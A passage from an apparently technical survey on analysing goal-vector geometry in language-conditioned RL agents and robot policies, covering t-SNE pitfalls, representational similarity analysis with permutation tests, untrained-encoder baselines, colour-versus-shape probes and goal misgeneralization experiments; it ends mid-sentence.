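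IMAGINE also invents goals. If its known goals include "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Across ten training runs, the agent succeeded on 95% of attempts at goals the partner had described. On held-out goals, it succeeded on 76% with invention and 51% without. The partner never described growing a plant, and at first the agent brought plants food and water equally often, as it would for animals. After practising on invented goals, it shifted towards water, the only supply that makes plants grow.

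Colas and colleagues used t-SNE, with a perplexity of 20 and 5,000 iterations, to map the goal vectors from one run. They coloured the same map by predicate ("go", "grasp" or "grow"), by colour word and by object category. The goals seemed to be organised mainly by predicate and then by colour, while object types and categories didn't seem to be strongly represented. 5,000 iterations is probably enough, since Wattenberg and colleagues found that it generally was for their small examples. A weakness is that the map shows only one run, while the success rates come from ten.

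The perplexity setting may also have made grouping by object type harder to see. Only eight of Playground's 256 achievable goals mention "cat" ("grasp" or "grow", each with "red", "blue", "green" or "any"), and only four mention any given piece of furniture. At perplexity 20, the neighbourhood of a cat goal has to include a dozen goals about something else, however tightly the cat goals cluster. Combinations of predicate and colour, such as "grasp red", cover 24 to 38 goals each, which suits this setting much better. Categories within those groups have a similar problem, since "grow red" includes only 11 animal goals. A second map at perplexity 5 would show whether the setting matters.

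### Why the gates show object type and the map doesn't

Object type is easy to see elsewhere in the same agent. As in the Doom agent, the goal vector controls a set of gates, which Colas and colleagues call attention vectors. Here the gates multiply each object's features instead of maps over an image. For "go top", they highlight the agent's vertical position. For "grow" goals, the reward function's gates highlight the change in an object's size, and the policy's gates highlight the object's position as well.

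For goals that name an object, the gates detect mismatches rather than matches. Under "grasp red dog", the gate for the dog feature is near 0 and the gates for the other types are near 1. A dog's type features therefore produce almost no signal, while a cat's pass through and mark it as the wrong object.

The gates receive information about the sentence only through the goal vector, so the vector must encode the object type. The differences due to type can still be too small to show on the map, because t-SNE uses only the distances between vectors. Suppose changing the predicate moves the goal vector by 5, changing the colour moves it by 3 and changing the object type moves it by 0.5, all at right angles. Type then contributes less than 1% of the squared distance between two goals that differ in all three. But if a gate has a weight of 20 along the type direction, changing the type changes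 its input by 10, which is enough to move the gate from 0.007 to 0.993.

The agent also doesn't need to place cats near dogs to understand "animal". The features don't include categories, so the agent can learn "animal" as a word that closes ten gates at once. Colas and colleagues tested this with goals the partner never described, such as "grasp any animal", and the policy handled them very well without further training. A faint pattern on the map is therefore poor evidence that the agent hasn't learned a distinction.

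### When a map shows difficulty

The opposite mistake is to see meaning in a pattern that has another cause. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning to find objects in scanned homes, with side tasks, such as predicting its own actions, and extra rewards for exploring. Its goals are 21 object categories rather than sentences, each given as a one-hot vector for which the network learns 32 numbers.

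In a PCA map of the 21 vectors, table, chair and cushion lay together, and so did toilet, sink, bathtub and shower. The agent usually succeeded on the first group and usually failed on the second, so the map may only show how hard the goals are, not that the agent had learned which objects share a room. Ye and colleagues pointed this out and warned that it is difficult to draw falsifiable conclusions from such embeddings.

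Training could produce this grouping even if the network learned nothing about bathrooms. At every step the network estimates how much reward it will still receive, and the goal vector is an input to that estimate. Goals the agent usually fails to reach all need a low estimate, which may push their vectors in the same direction. Category frequency could also explain the grouping, because the agent did worse on rarer categories.

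The map is also incomplete. Ye and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 10 for the goal vectors. The ratio is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, and it would be exactly 10 if ten directions shared the variance equally. At this ratio, the first two axes can hold at most 45% of the variance, so the map omits more than half of the variance among the goal vectors. With 21 household objects on a plane, some neighbours will also look sensible by chance. If the table had landed beside the sink, for example, someone could have interpreted them as a kitchen group.

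A useful test would look at goals for which room and difficulty predict different positions on the map. Television monitors were the one category on which the main agent failed, and televisions tend to stand near tables, chairs and cushions. The television should appear near that furniture if the map groups goals by room, but near the bathtub if it groups them by success.

### The same checks on a recent agent

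*DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maps instructions from a BabyAI level with about 6,000 tasks. The agent learns by offline reinforcement learning, using a fixed collection of recorded episodes without acting in the environment. DAIL changes a standard method, CQL, in two ways. It estimates the whole distribution of future reward instead of the average, and it adds an alignment loss that pulls each instruction's vector towards a vector for an episode that carried it out and away from those for other episodes.

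In the t-SNE maps, CQL's representations of "pick up" and "go to" instructions overlap, as do those for opening a door and going to one. DAIL separates these and forms smaller clusters by object type and colour. The maps were consistent across three training runs. The researchers also computed silhouette scores on the original vectors, grouping instructions that require the same action on the same kind of object in the same colour. DAIL scored 0.127 and CQL −0.030. DAIL does improve on CQL, but its clusters are much weaker than they look in the maps, since a score of 0.127 means that a typical instruction is only about 13% closer to its own group than to the nearest other one.

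The alignment loss may explain the difference between the agents. It trains instructions to match different episodes, so it should produce some separation. Shared words can't explain the difference, because CQL receives the same sentences and both agents use CLIP's frozen text encoder with one trained layer on top.

Difficulty doesn't explain the main result either. DAIL's map separates "go to" tasks from "pick up" tasks even though its success rates on them are nearly the same, at 96.5% and 94.9%. CQL's success rates differ more, at 92.2% and 83.8%, but its map mixes the two. Difficulty could still be a confound for "put next to" tasks, where DAIL succeeds only 57.9% of the time, though these instructions also differ from the others by naming two objects.

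It is less clear whether the clusters help the agent. Xie and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two additions. With alignment alone, the silhouette score was 0.110 and the success rate 83.3%. With the reward distribution alone, the score was only 0.024, but the agent still succeeded on 82.2% of tasks.

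## Testing for colour, object type and relations

The silhouette scores for DAIL treat action, object type and colour as one grouping, so they don't reveal which of these organises the goal vectors. Each property needs its own test, and even "the goals have colour structure" can mean several things:

- Goals that share a colour word have similar vectors.
- Their vectors are more similar than the shared word alone would make them.
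- The colours have the arrangement that people see, with purple near blue and far from yellow.

Each of these claims is harder to establish than the one before. The first can be true even of an untrained encoder. Similarity that goes beyond shared words must come from training, and an arrangement by hue also requires a source of information about hue, which some simulated worlds lack.

### Representational similarity analysis with 24 goals

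BabyAI's four object types and six colours give 24 goals of the form "go to the red ball", and so 276 pairs of goals. Of these pairs, 36 share a colour (6 for each colour), 60 share an object type (15 for each type), and 180 share neither.

Representational similarity analysis compares the agent's similarity matrix with one that a hypothesis predicts:

1. Take the 276 distances on one side of the diagonal of the agent's matrix.
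2. Build a second matrix from the hypothesis. For colour, enter 0 for a pair that shares a colour and 1 for any other pair.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of entries. Ranks are appropriate because the hypothesis predicts which pairs are closer but not by how much.
4. Shuffle the goals' labels many times and recalculate, to find out how high the correlation gets by chance.

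In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) used 0-and-1 matrices of this kind to test whether a language model's word embeddings group words by part of speech.

A common rank correlation is Kendall's tau-a. It takes every two entries and checks whether both matrices put them in the same order ($C$ cases) or in opposite orders ($D$ cases). Ties count as neither. With $n$ entries,

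$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

*Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*, a study of the brain's visual system, recommends this measure for matrices that predict many ties. The colour matrix is an extreme case because it contains only two values. Of the 37,950 comparisons among its 276 entries, it predicts a difference in only 36 × 240 = 8,640, so even an agent that fits the prediction perfectly scores 0.23. The maximum for object type is 0.34.

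An encoder with perfectly clean colour structure can also score much lower. Suppose the 60 pairs of goals that share a type are closest together, followed by the 36 pairs that share a colour and then the 180 that share neither. The correlation for colour is then (6,480 − 2,160)/37,950, or 0.11. Papadimitriou and Prince likewise expect low values, because each hypothesis covers only one simple property. They recommend comparing hypotheses or stages of training with one another instead of judging a correlation by its absolute size.

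### Permutation tests and rival explanations

The 276 entries are not independent, because every goal appears in 23 of them and one odd vector can shift all 23. Ordinary significance formulas assume independence, so they would exaggerate the evidence. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the 24 labels, which moves whole rows and columns together. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* used 1,000 shuffles and required the real correlation to exceed 95% of the shuffled ones. If $k$ of $N$ shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$, so 1,000 shuffles cannot give a value below about 0.001.

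For colour, it is better to shuffle the labels within each object type. An encoder that groups goals by type and ignores colour has an expected correlation of −0.06 with the colour matrix, because two goals that share a colour always differ in type. Shuffling within types preserves that grouping, so the chance distribution is centred on −0.06 instead of zero.

To test several explanations at once, a researcher can regress the agent's distances on rival matrices:

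$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C_{ij} + \beta_T T_{ij} + \beta_S\,|s_i - s_j| + \beta_U U_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is 1 if goals $i$ and $j$ differ in colour, $T_{ij}$ is 1 if they differ in type, $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on goal $i$, and $U_{ij}$ is the distance between the two goals in an untrained encoder. The success term addresses a problem raised by Ye and colleagues, that goals may cluster only because they are similarly hard. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses the same approach to compare language models with brain activity, and includes competing matrices for an untrained model and for stimulus length. The significance of each coefficient should again be tested by shuffling.

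Regression can't separate colour and type from word overlap in this design. The only content words two instructions can share are the colour word and the type word, so a matrix of shared-word counts adds no information once the regression includes both properties.

### What an untrained encoder already shows

Suppose an encoder gives every word a random vector and adds up the vectors in the sentence. It has learned nothing, but "go to the red ball" and "go to the red key" still have four of five vectors in common. After subtracting the average goal vector, the expected correlations among the 24 goals are those in the top row:

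| Untrained encoder | Pairs sharing a colour | Pairs sharing a type | Pairs sharing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words count equally | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| The object word counts double | −0.04 | 0.74 | −0.30 |

The bottom row is closer to an untrained GRU. Its small random weights keep its gates near one half, so each new word roughly halves the contribution of the words before it. In "red ball", "ball" comes last and so has about twice the influence of "red". The matrix then shows strong blocks for object type and much weaker ones for colour, only because English puts the adjective before the noun. Before concluding that an agent gives more weight to type than colour, a researcher could train it on instructions like "go to the ball red" and see whether colour then shows the stronger blocks.

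Random encoders can do well even on demanding tests of sentence meaning. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built sentence encoders with random weights and trained only a simple classifier on top for each task. Across ten tasks, their best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, both of which are trained encoders. Its predictions of how similar people judge two sentences to be reached a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.77 for InferSent. But these random encoders received pretrained word vectors, which already place "crimson" near "red". An agent that starts with random word vectors has no such information, so its untrained encoder can reflect only which words two instructions share and where they occur.

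In their main experiments, Chan and colleagues compare the trained GRU with one-hot goals but not with an untrained GRU, so shared words may explain much of the trained GRU's block structure. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) better separates the possible causes by comparing trained networks with untrained ones and with a baseline that assigns each word one fixed random vector. The untrained comparison should also include the agent's own starting weights. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the embeddings of rare words keep some of the relationships they had at random initialisation, while those of the most frequent words lose them completely.

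Stronger blocks after training would show that the agent's experience had amplified the difference between colours. Establishing similarity beyond shared words requires instructions that use different words for the same colour. A researcher could give each colour two names, such as "red" and "crimson", which would make 48 instructions. The encoder would have to be trained from scratch, because a pretrained one could already have learned the synonyms from text. Of the possible pairs of instructions, 72 would have the same colour but different colour names and different object types, while 720 would share neither colour nor type. An untrained encoder should not place the two instructions in each of the 72 pairs closer together than those in the 720. If the trained encoder does, it has learned that the two names have the same consequences.

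### One-hot goals, repeated training and held-out combinations

One-hot goals share no words, so if an agent trained on them still develops colour blocks, those blocks must come from the task. A blank matrix like the one Chan and colleagues found is weaker evidence, because random starting values may obscure what the agent learned.

The permutation test accounts for chance among the goals but not for chance in training, so the whole analysis needs to be repeated on several agents trained with different random seeds. In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019), networks fine-tuned to predict words gave similar matrices from one run to the next, while networks fine-tuned on other tasks were less consistent. If an encoder has no tendency towards colour structure, the colour coefficient will still be positive in both of two runs a quarter of the time, but in all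 of six runs only one time in 64.

Repeated runs also provide a realistic upper limit on how well a colour matrix can predict an agent's geometry, since it can't be expected to do better than another agent with the same training. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, uses the correlation between separately trained models of the same kind as this limit. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, developed cross-validation methods that guard against overfitting to both the particular subjects and stimuli. For goal vectors, the subjects would be trained agents and the stimuli would be instructions.

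Finally, some combinations should be left out of training. If the agent has practised with red keys and blue balls but never a red ball, the vector for "red ball" can't come from direct practice. The vector's position alone proves little, since an untrained encoder also places "red ball" near other red goals and other balls. The position becomes informative when it changes with training and the agent also succeeds at the new goal.

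### Does red minus blue mean the same for balls and keys?

Colour blocks don't establish that the encoder represents colour separately from object type. It might represent "red" one way for balls and another way for keys. One test compares two differences:

$$v_{\text{red ball}} - v_{\text{blue ball}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{red key}} - v_{\text{blue key}}.$$

If colour and type simply add up, the two differences are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. In the toy example of torches and pillars, both differences are (2, −2, 0, 0). The cosine similarity of unrelated vectors would be close to zero. The 15 pairs of colours and 6 pairs of types give 90 such comparisons. The two differences must not share a goal, because a shared goal makes them similar even when the goal vectors are random. For random vectors, the cosine similarity between "red ball minus blue ball" and "red ball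 minus green ball" is about 0.5, since "red ball" appears in both.

A related calculation uses all 24 goals at once. Write each vector as an overall average, a part for its colour, a part for its type and a remainder:

$$v_{ct} = m + a_c + b_t + e_{ct}.$$

With their average subtracted, the 24 vectors can vary along 23 independent directions. Colour can account for 5 of these, type for 3 and the remainder for 15. Colour and type together would therefore account for about 35% of the variance even if the vectors had no structure. A value near 100% would mean that the encoder builds each goal almost entirely by adding a colour vector and a type vector.

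The other test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. The researcher trains it to predict colour from the goal vectors for balls, boxes and keys, then tests it on doors, and repeats this with each type left out in turn. Random guessing would be right one time in six. If the probe succeeds on the types left out of training, the goal vectors represent colour in a way that doesn't depend on type. Goal vectors made by adding random word vectors also pass both tests, so a high score shows that the agent's goal vector is compositional but not that the agent learned to make it so.

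The nearest evidence from large models concerns images rather than instructions. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, which are pretrained to answer questions about images and don't control a robot. The researchers averaged each model's activations over images of, say, a red square in many positions, then subtracted the average over all images. Doing this for every combination of six colours and six shapes gave 36 vectors. Vectors for objects with the same colour or shape were clearly more similar than vectors for objects that shared neither, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. Other ways of extracting the vectors gave the same pattern, though one is weaker evidence because it keeps only the ten main directions of variation, the number that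 a purely additive code would need.

Savietto and colleagues also ran a kind of cross-type test, using colour vectors extracted from images of simple synthetic shapes. They replaced one colour's vector with another's while the model processed a photograph. The model reported the new colour 85% to 96% of the time, depending on which model was tested, for instance calling a red rose blue. The colour vectors therefore work on objects quite different from those they came from. They come from the visual side of the models, so the result does not show whether a robot policy encodes "red" in an instruction in the same way.

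### Do similar hues lie close together?

The 0-and-1 colour matrix treats red and purple as no more alike than red and green. Testing for hue requires a matrix with graded distances. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues developed a method for language models trained only on text in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They took the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. They then gave each name the average position of its chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look.

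For the models, the researchers put each colour word into 366 template sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations at each layer. They then compared the two 18-by-18 matrices with Kendall's tau. BERT scored 0.24 at its best layer and 0.19 on average. When the researchers randomly reassigned the CIELAB positions, no model's correlation was significant, so the language models' representations contain some of the structure of human colour vision.

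Simpler methods found much of that structure too. fastText, which assigns each word a single vector regardless of context, scored 0.23, and simple counts of which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17. BERT's 0.24 comes from the best of its many layers, which gives it an advantage. The agreement came mostly from broad groups, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink, rather than from the order of colours within a group. Text evidently contains some information about hue, which a pretrained encoder could pass on to an agent.

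*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) extended this work to newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. It measured agreement with CIELAB using centred kernel alignment, the score that *VLA-Trace* uses to compare robot policies. Agreement was weak, mostly between 0 and 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. It peaked in the early layers and had fallen by about 80% by the last layer. For English descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", the peak was between 0.31 and 0.41 and occurred in the word embeddings or the layer just after them. For descriptions without a basic colour word, such as "dull teal", the peak was at most 0.10.

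Robot instructions usually contain basic colour words, which are the favourable case for finding hue structure. But in a VLA, that structure may be easiest to find near the word embeddings, far from the layers that produce movement. The comparison should include the original vision-language model, as in *VLA-Trace*.

Loyola and colleagues report that a probe reads colour properties more accurately from layers with better agreement, but the evidence is mixed. In one model, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.70, but only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they tested were significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

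Images give a clearer arrangement. Savietto and colleagues extracted vectors for 100 evenly spaced hues and found that they formed a closed loop, as on a colour wheel, but with the hues that English speakers call green bunched tightly together. When the models had to choose the most similar colour, their confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity of these vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with distance on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) tests image encoders against a model of human colour categories and, in reviewing earlier work, argues for several complementary measures instead of a single score. An encoder that bunches the greens together may match human colour naming well but CIELAB poorly.

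### Why BabyAI is too small for a hue test

One of BabyAI's six colours is grey, which has no hue. The remaining five have a natural order around the colour wheel: red, yellow, green, blue, purple and back to red. A researcher could test whether the goal vectors go around in the same order. Since neither the starting point nor the direction matters, the number of possible orders is

$$\frac{(5-1)!}{2} = 12.$$

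With five hues, a random arrangement matches the correct circular order with probability 1/12 (0.083), so even a perfect result can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With a sixth hue, such as orange, there would be 60 orders and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.017. IMAGINE's Playground has only red, green and blue, which have one circular order, so every agent would pass.

Using CIELAB distances instead of colour order alone would help. The five colours are not evenly spaced, so all 120 ways of labelling them can give different scores, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.008. But the result would still depend on only ten distances, and one unusual colour would affect four of them.

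BabyAI has a more basic problem. According to Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, its standard observations describe each cell with three integers, for the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent never receives red, green and blue light values, so it can't discover that purple looks more like blue than like yellow. If such an agent did represent hues in order, the order would have to come from a pretrained encoder, coincidence or the numbering. If the integers follow the order in which the platform's description lists the colours (red, green, blue, purple, yellow, grey), a network that treats them as quantities would place green, blue and purple in a row, as the colour wheel does. Training more agents wouldn't remove this bias, because all of them would receive the same numbers. A fair test needs more than five hues and an agent that learns from colour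 images.

### Same words, different roles

Instructions about relations between objects can test whether a goal vector encodes more than which words appear. "Put the red ball next to the blue key" and "put the blue key next to the red ball" contain the same words but require the agent to carry different objects. An encoder that adds up word vectors gives both instructions the same goal vector. If the two vectors differ, the encoder must be sensitive to word order.

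An untrained GRU also produces different vectors for the two sentences, so the difference alone doesn't show that the encoder represents roles. The test needs a comparison with reorderings that leave the task unchanged, which BabyAI provides because "and" doesn't specify which task comes first. "Go to the red ball and go to the blue key" means the same as "go to the blue key and go to the red ball." A researcher can divide the average distance between role-swapped instructions by the average distance between these equivalent instructions, before and after training. If the ratio rises, training has made the encoder relatively more sensitive to changes of order that affect the task.

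A further test asks whether the encoder represents roles consistently. Let $v_{AB}$ be the vector for "put A next to B", and suppose it is the sum of one part for A as the object to move, $m_A$, and another for B as the destination, $t_B$. Swapping the roles then changes the vector by

$$D_{AB} = v_{AB} - v_{BA} = (m_A - t_A) - (m_B - t_B).$$

Therefore, $D_{AB} + D_{BC} = D_{AC}$ for any three objects. An encoder that memorised each instruction separately would satisfy this equation only by chance. Simple addition with position-dependent weights would satisfy it even without training, so this test also needs the untrained comparison.

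These tests won't work on IMAGINE or on Milano and Nolfi's agent, because each instruction those agents receive names only one object. DAIL's BabyAI level includes "put next to" tasks, so it would be a natural place to start. "Left" and "right" raise a similar question for VLAs, though the more informative evidence there comes from behaviour.

### DECSTR, an agent with relations built in

In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) supplied the relations between objects instead of having their agent learn them. The agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm with three coloured blocks and describes any scene with nine yes-or-no values. Three record whether each pair of blocks is close together, and six record whether one block is above another, with a separate value for each direction. These values have 512 possible combinations,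 of which 35 are physically reachable.

DECSTR first learns without language. It chooses a configuration it has already encountered as its goal, and receives a reward when the nine values match. It practises by reinforcement learning until it can reach all 35 configurations. Then a program that plays a social partner describes changes in the scene with sentences such as "get red above green". A separate network learns from 5,000 examples to use a sentence and the current configuration to generate configurations that would fulfil the instruction. The agent pursues one of these, and can try another if it fails.

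"Red above green" and "green above red" are always different goals for this agent, because they set different values. The agent's designers also determined the distances between goals. A red block on a green one differs from the reverse stack in two of the nine values, but from the same blocks side by side in only one. A similarity matrix of these configurations would therefore show well-organised relations without providing any evidence about learning.

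DECSTR does learn the connection between sentences and configurations. When Akakzia and colleagues held out some sentences during training, 99% of the configurations generated for them were valid, and these included 90% of all the valid ones. Systematic confusion about which block goes on top would have produced many invalid configurations. A recurrent network encodes each sentence for the generator, and the structure in this encoding does come from training, so a researcher could apply the role-swap tests to the encoding.

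The researchers also trained a version that learned directly from the 102 instructions, without the intermediate configurations. It succeeded on 76% of them, compared with 89% for DECSTR on its first attempt. It always moved blocks together or apart when instructed, but never learned to stack them. It may have failed to represent "above", or it may have failed because stacking is harder to discover by trial and error. The success rates don't show which.

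## What shapes the similarity: perception, action and word use

DECSTR uses a predefined distance between the goals "red above green" and "green above red". Most agents have no predefined distances between goals, so the arrangement of their goal vectors has to come from what the agent perceives, what it does, or which words its instructions share. Shared words are the hardest of these influences to rule out, and the simplest way to do so is to give the agent one-word instructions.

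### Fifty-six words with nothing in common

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, built an agent that learns single-word instructions by reinforcement learning. It acts in DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D world. Each episode starts at the back of a small room with two rotating objects at the front. The agent receives one word and an 84-by-84-pixel colour image, and has eight movements and 100 time steps. Bumping into the right object earns 10 points and bumping into the wrong one costs 10. The 56 words belong to five classes:

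| Class | Number of words | Example | The right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 40 | "pencil" | A pencil of any colour |
| Colours | 10 | "blue" | Any blue object |
| Patterns | 2 | "striped" | Any striped object |
| Relative shades | 2 | "darker" | The darker of the two objects |
| Directions | 2 | "left" | The object further to the left |

A lookup table gives each word its own randomly initialized vector, so the input is effectively a one-hot goal. The network joins the word vector to the image features, passes both through a linear layer, and feeds the result to an LSTM that produces the action probabilities.

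After training, a t-SNE map of the word vectors showed the classes in separate regions. Shared words can't explain this, and neither can a pretrained encoder, because the agent didn't have one. The classes match grammatical categories (shape words are nouns and colour words are adjectives), but the agent never received a sentence, so it couldn't have learned them from grammar. The grouping must come from the task. Chan and colleagues saw no such grouping in their one-hot agent, but that agent had not practised everything in the comparison, whereas this one had.

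The ten colour words may have similar vectors because they all require the rest of the network to compare the two objects by colour and ignore their shape. Reward would then push the ten vectors in a common direction, as well as in the directions that separate red from blue. Difficulty is another possible explanation, as it was for the household objects that Ye and colleagues mapped, because the agent may have found colour words easier than shape words. Hill and colleagues presented all words equally often, so word frequency can't explain the similarity, but this meant that 71% of episodes used a shape word.

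The learning curves suggest that words share something useful inside the agent. An agent that had already learned 20 words learned new ones faster than an agent that had learned two, although both could already see and move. An agent also mastered the 40 shape words sooner if it started with two of them and moved on to five, then ten, then all 40. Learning was also faster with a side task of predicting, from a stored view and word, whether the episode had earned a reward. Chan and colleagues found that similarity structure made no difference to final success on single goals, which is compatible with an advantage in learning speed. The curves show the agent at its best, since each averages the top five of 16 runs with different training settings.

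### Which visual layers a word draws on

In a convolutional network, early layers respond to simple properties of small patches, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Hill and colleagues modified their agent to measure which layers each kind of word draws on, a method they call layerwise attention:

1. Each of the three visual layers outputs a grid of $n_i \times n_i$ cells, with $k_i$ numbers per cell.
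2. A separate linear layer for each grid converts every cell to $K$ numbers, the length of the word vector $e$.
3. The network stacks the converted cells from all three grids into one table $T$, which has $d = n_1^2+n_2^2+n_3^2$ rows.
4. It multiplies the table by the word vector and applies a softmax, which gives every cell a weight. The $d$ weights add up to 1.
5. Within each layer, it adds up the original cells $v_{i,p}$ according to their weights, and joins the three sums to the word vector.

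In symbols,

$$w = \mathrm{softmax}(Te), \qquad r_i = \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{layer } i} w_p\, v_{i,p}.$$

This is a form of cross-attention in which the query comes from the word and the attention weight is divided among the cells of all three layers. The total weight on a layer's cells measures how much the word depends on that layer.

Colour and shade words drew more on the early layers, and shape words drew comparatively more on the later ones. We would expect this because an object's colour is already present in its pixels, while its outline depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

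Early layers have more cells, so only the comparison between words is informative here. In a common three-layer design for images of this size, the grids have 20 × 20, 9 × 9 and 7 × 7 cells, so attention spread evenly over all cells would give the first layer 75% of the weight without any special connection to colour. The comparison is also between separate agents, each trained on one type of word. An agent that learns only colours may develop different visual layers from one that learns only shapes, so the result doesn't establish that a single agent attends to different layers for colour words and shape words.

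### Is "left" a place or a movement?

Hill and colleagues also measured how much of the activity entering the layer that combines words and images came from each. For direction words, the images contributed much less than they did for other word classes. They concluded that the agent grounds direction words in action more than in vision.

An agent could learn "left" as a route without representing any relation between the objects. The two objects always stand in the same two positions and the agent always starts near the back of the room, so "left" calls for roughly the same walk in every episode, whatever the objects are. Placing both objects on the same side of the room would help distinguish learning a route from learning a relation, because the left-hand object would no longer be at the end of the usual walk. A signal's strength is also only a rough guide to its influence.

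Recent robot policies sometimes treat even colour words as instructions to move along a particular route. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests VLAs, which learn from demonstrations, by recombining positions (top or bottom) with colours (red or blue). GR00T N1.6 followed every instruction that named a position but only 5% of those that named a colour. Guessing would have given 50%, so the colour words clearly affected the robot, but in the wrong way. The paper's explanation is that "red" triggers a particular movement, such as moving down, without a visual check of where the red object is. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports a similar shortcut, in which an object's name sends the arm to where that object stood in training.

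If "red" and "bottom" lead to the same movement, their goal vectors may be close together. A researcher who sorts the similarity matrix by colour would miss this, and would need a hypothesis about movements to find it. The opposite failure is also possible. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that current VLAs have no explicit mechanism for aligning their action representations with the meanings of verbs, and that training relies on the assumption that an accurate trajectory will preserve the link to the instruction.

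### A word that fits both colour and shape

When young children hear a new word for an unfamiliar object, they usually assume it refers to the object's shape rather than its colour. Hill and colleagues copied the classic experiment on this shape bias. During training, a made-up word such as "dax" always referred to the same kind of object, for example a black pencil, and the agent saw no other pencils or black objects. In the test, it heard "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. It had never seen blue or a fork before, so it could only go by the matching shape or colour.

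The researchers repeated this with different vocabularies alongside the made-up words, and scored each agent over 1,000 test episodes:

| Shape words in training | Colour words in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Strong colour bias |
| 8 | 8 | Colour bias |
| 20 | 0 | Shape bias |

With equal numbers of shape and colour words, the agent still favoured colour. Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent receives colour directly in the pixels but has to learn to extract shape. The third row has more shape words than the second and no colour words, so we can't tell which change produced the shape bias. Testing a vocabulary of 20 shape words and 8 colour words would help separate the two explanations.

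In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a similar effect in image classifiers trained on labelled pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Before any training, a probe could already read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one network, and shape and texture less well. They then trained on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Colour remained almost perfectly readable, while shape became harder to read from some layers than before. Training strengthened the feature that was easiest to use and partly suppressed another that would have worked just as well. Their trained networks also resembled an untrained network more than they resembled networks trained on a different task, which is another reason to include an untrained encoder in any comparison of goal vectors.

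These results concern vision, and the colour bias may lie in the visual layers rather than in the vector for "dax". Comparing that vector with the average vectors for colour words and for shape words in each of the three agents would show whether the bias reaches the goal representation.

### Colour against shape in agents without language

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning agents that pursue one fixed goal, and training many of them takes little compute. In an earlier experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

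Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that result with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. In the original mazes, shrinking the agent's image had made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so they built a smaller maze with pure colours and objects that stay visible. This also cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

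Most of the first 100 agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. Agents that just preferred colour to shape would have chosen the gem both times. The results differed because a screen encodes yellow as full red and full green with no blue. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by looking only at the red channel or only at the green one, and both work equally well in training. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks exactly like its goal.

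The choice of channel depended on the random seed. On black backgrounds, about half the agents from the same training procedure preferred a red line and half a green one. This choice predicted much, but not all, of their apparent preference between colour and shape ($R^2 = 0.56$). Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel. When given a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and still strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

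Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found instead that shape usually guided their agents' choices more than colour did. Each agent first learned to reach one of 12 objects, which were crosses, diamonds, pluses or rings in black, red or blue, and some then trained on a second object. The researchers tested 108 such agents on every pair from a set of 24 objects, including new shapes and a new colour, with 100 episodes per pair. Crosses had the strongest effect on the agents' choices, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

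The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and these scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the pairs they had held out. They then fitted a model in which training on one goal raises the value of other objects according to a table of similarities between features. Let $\phi$ be a list with a 1 for each feature an object has, and let $M$ be the table. For an agent that starts with no preferences, the value of a new object relative to the goal $g$ is

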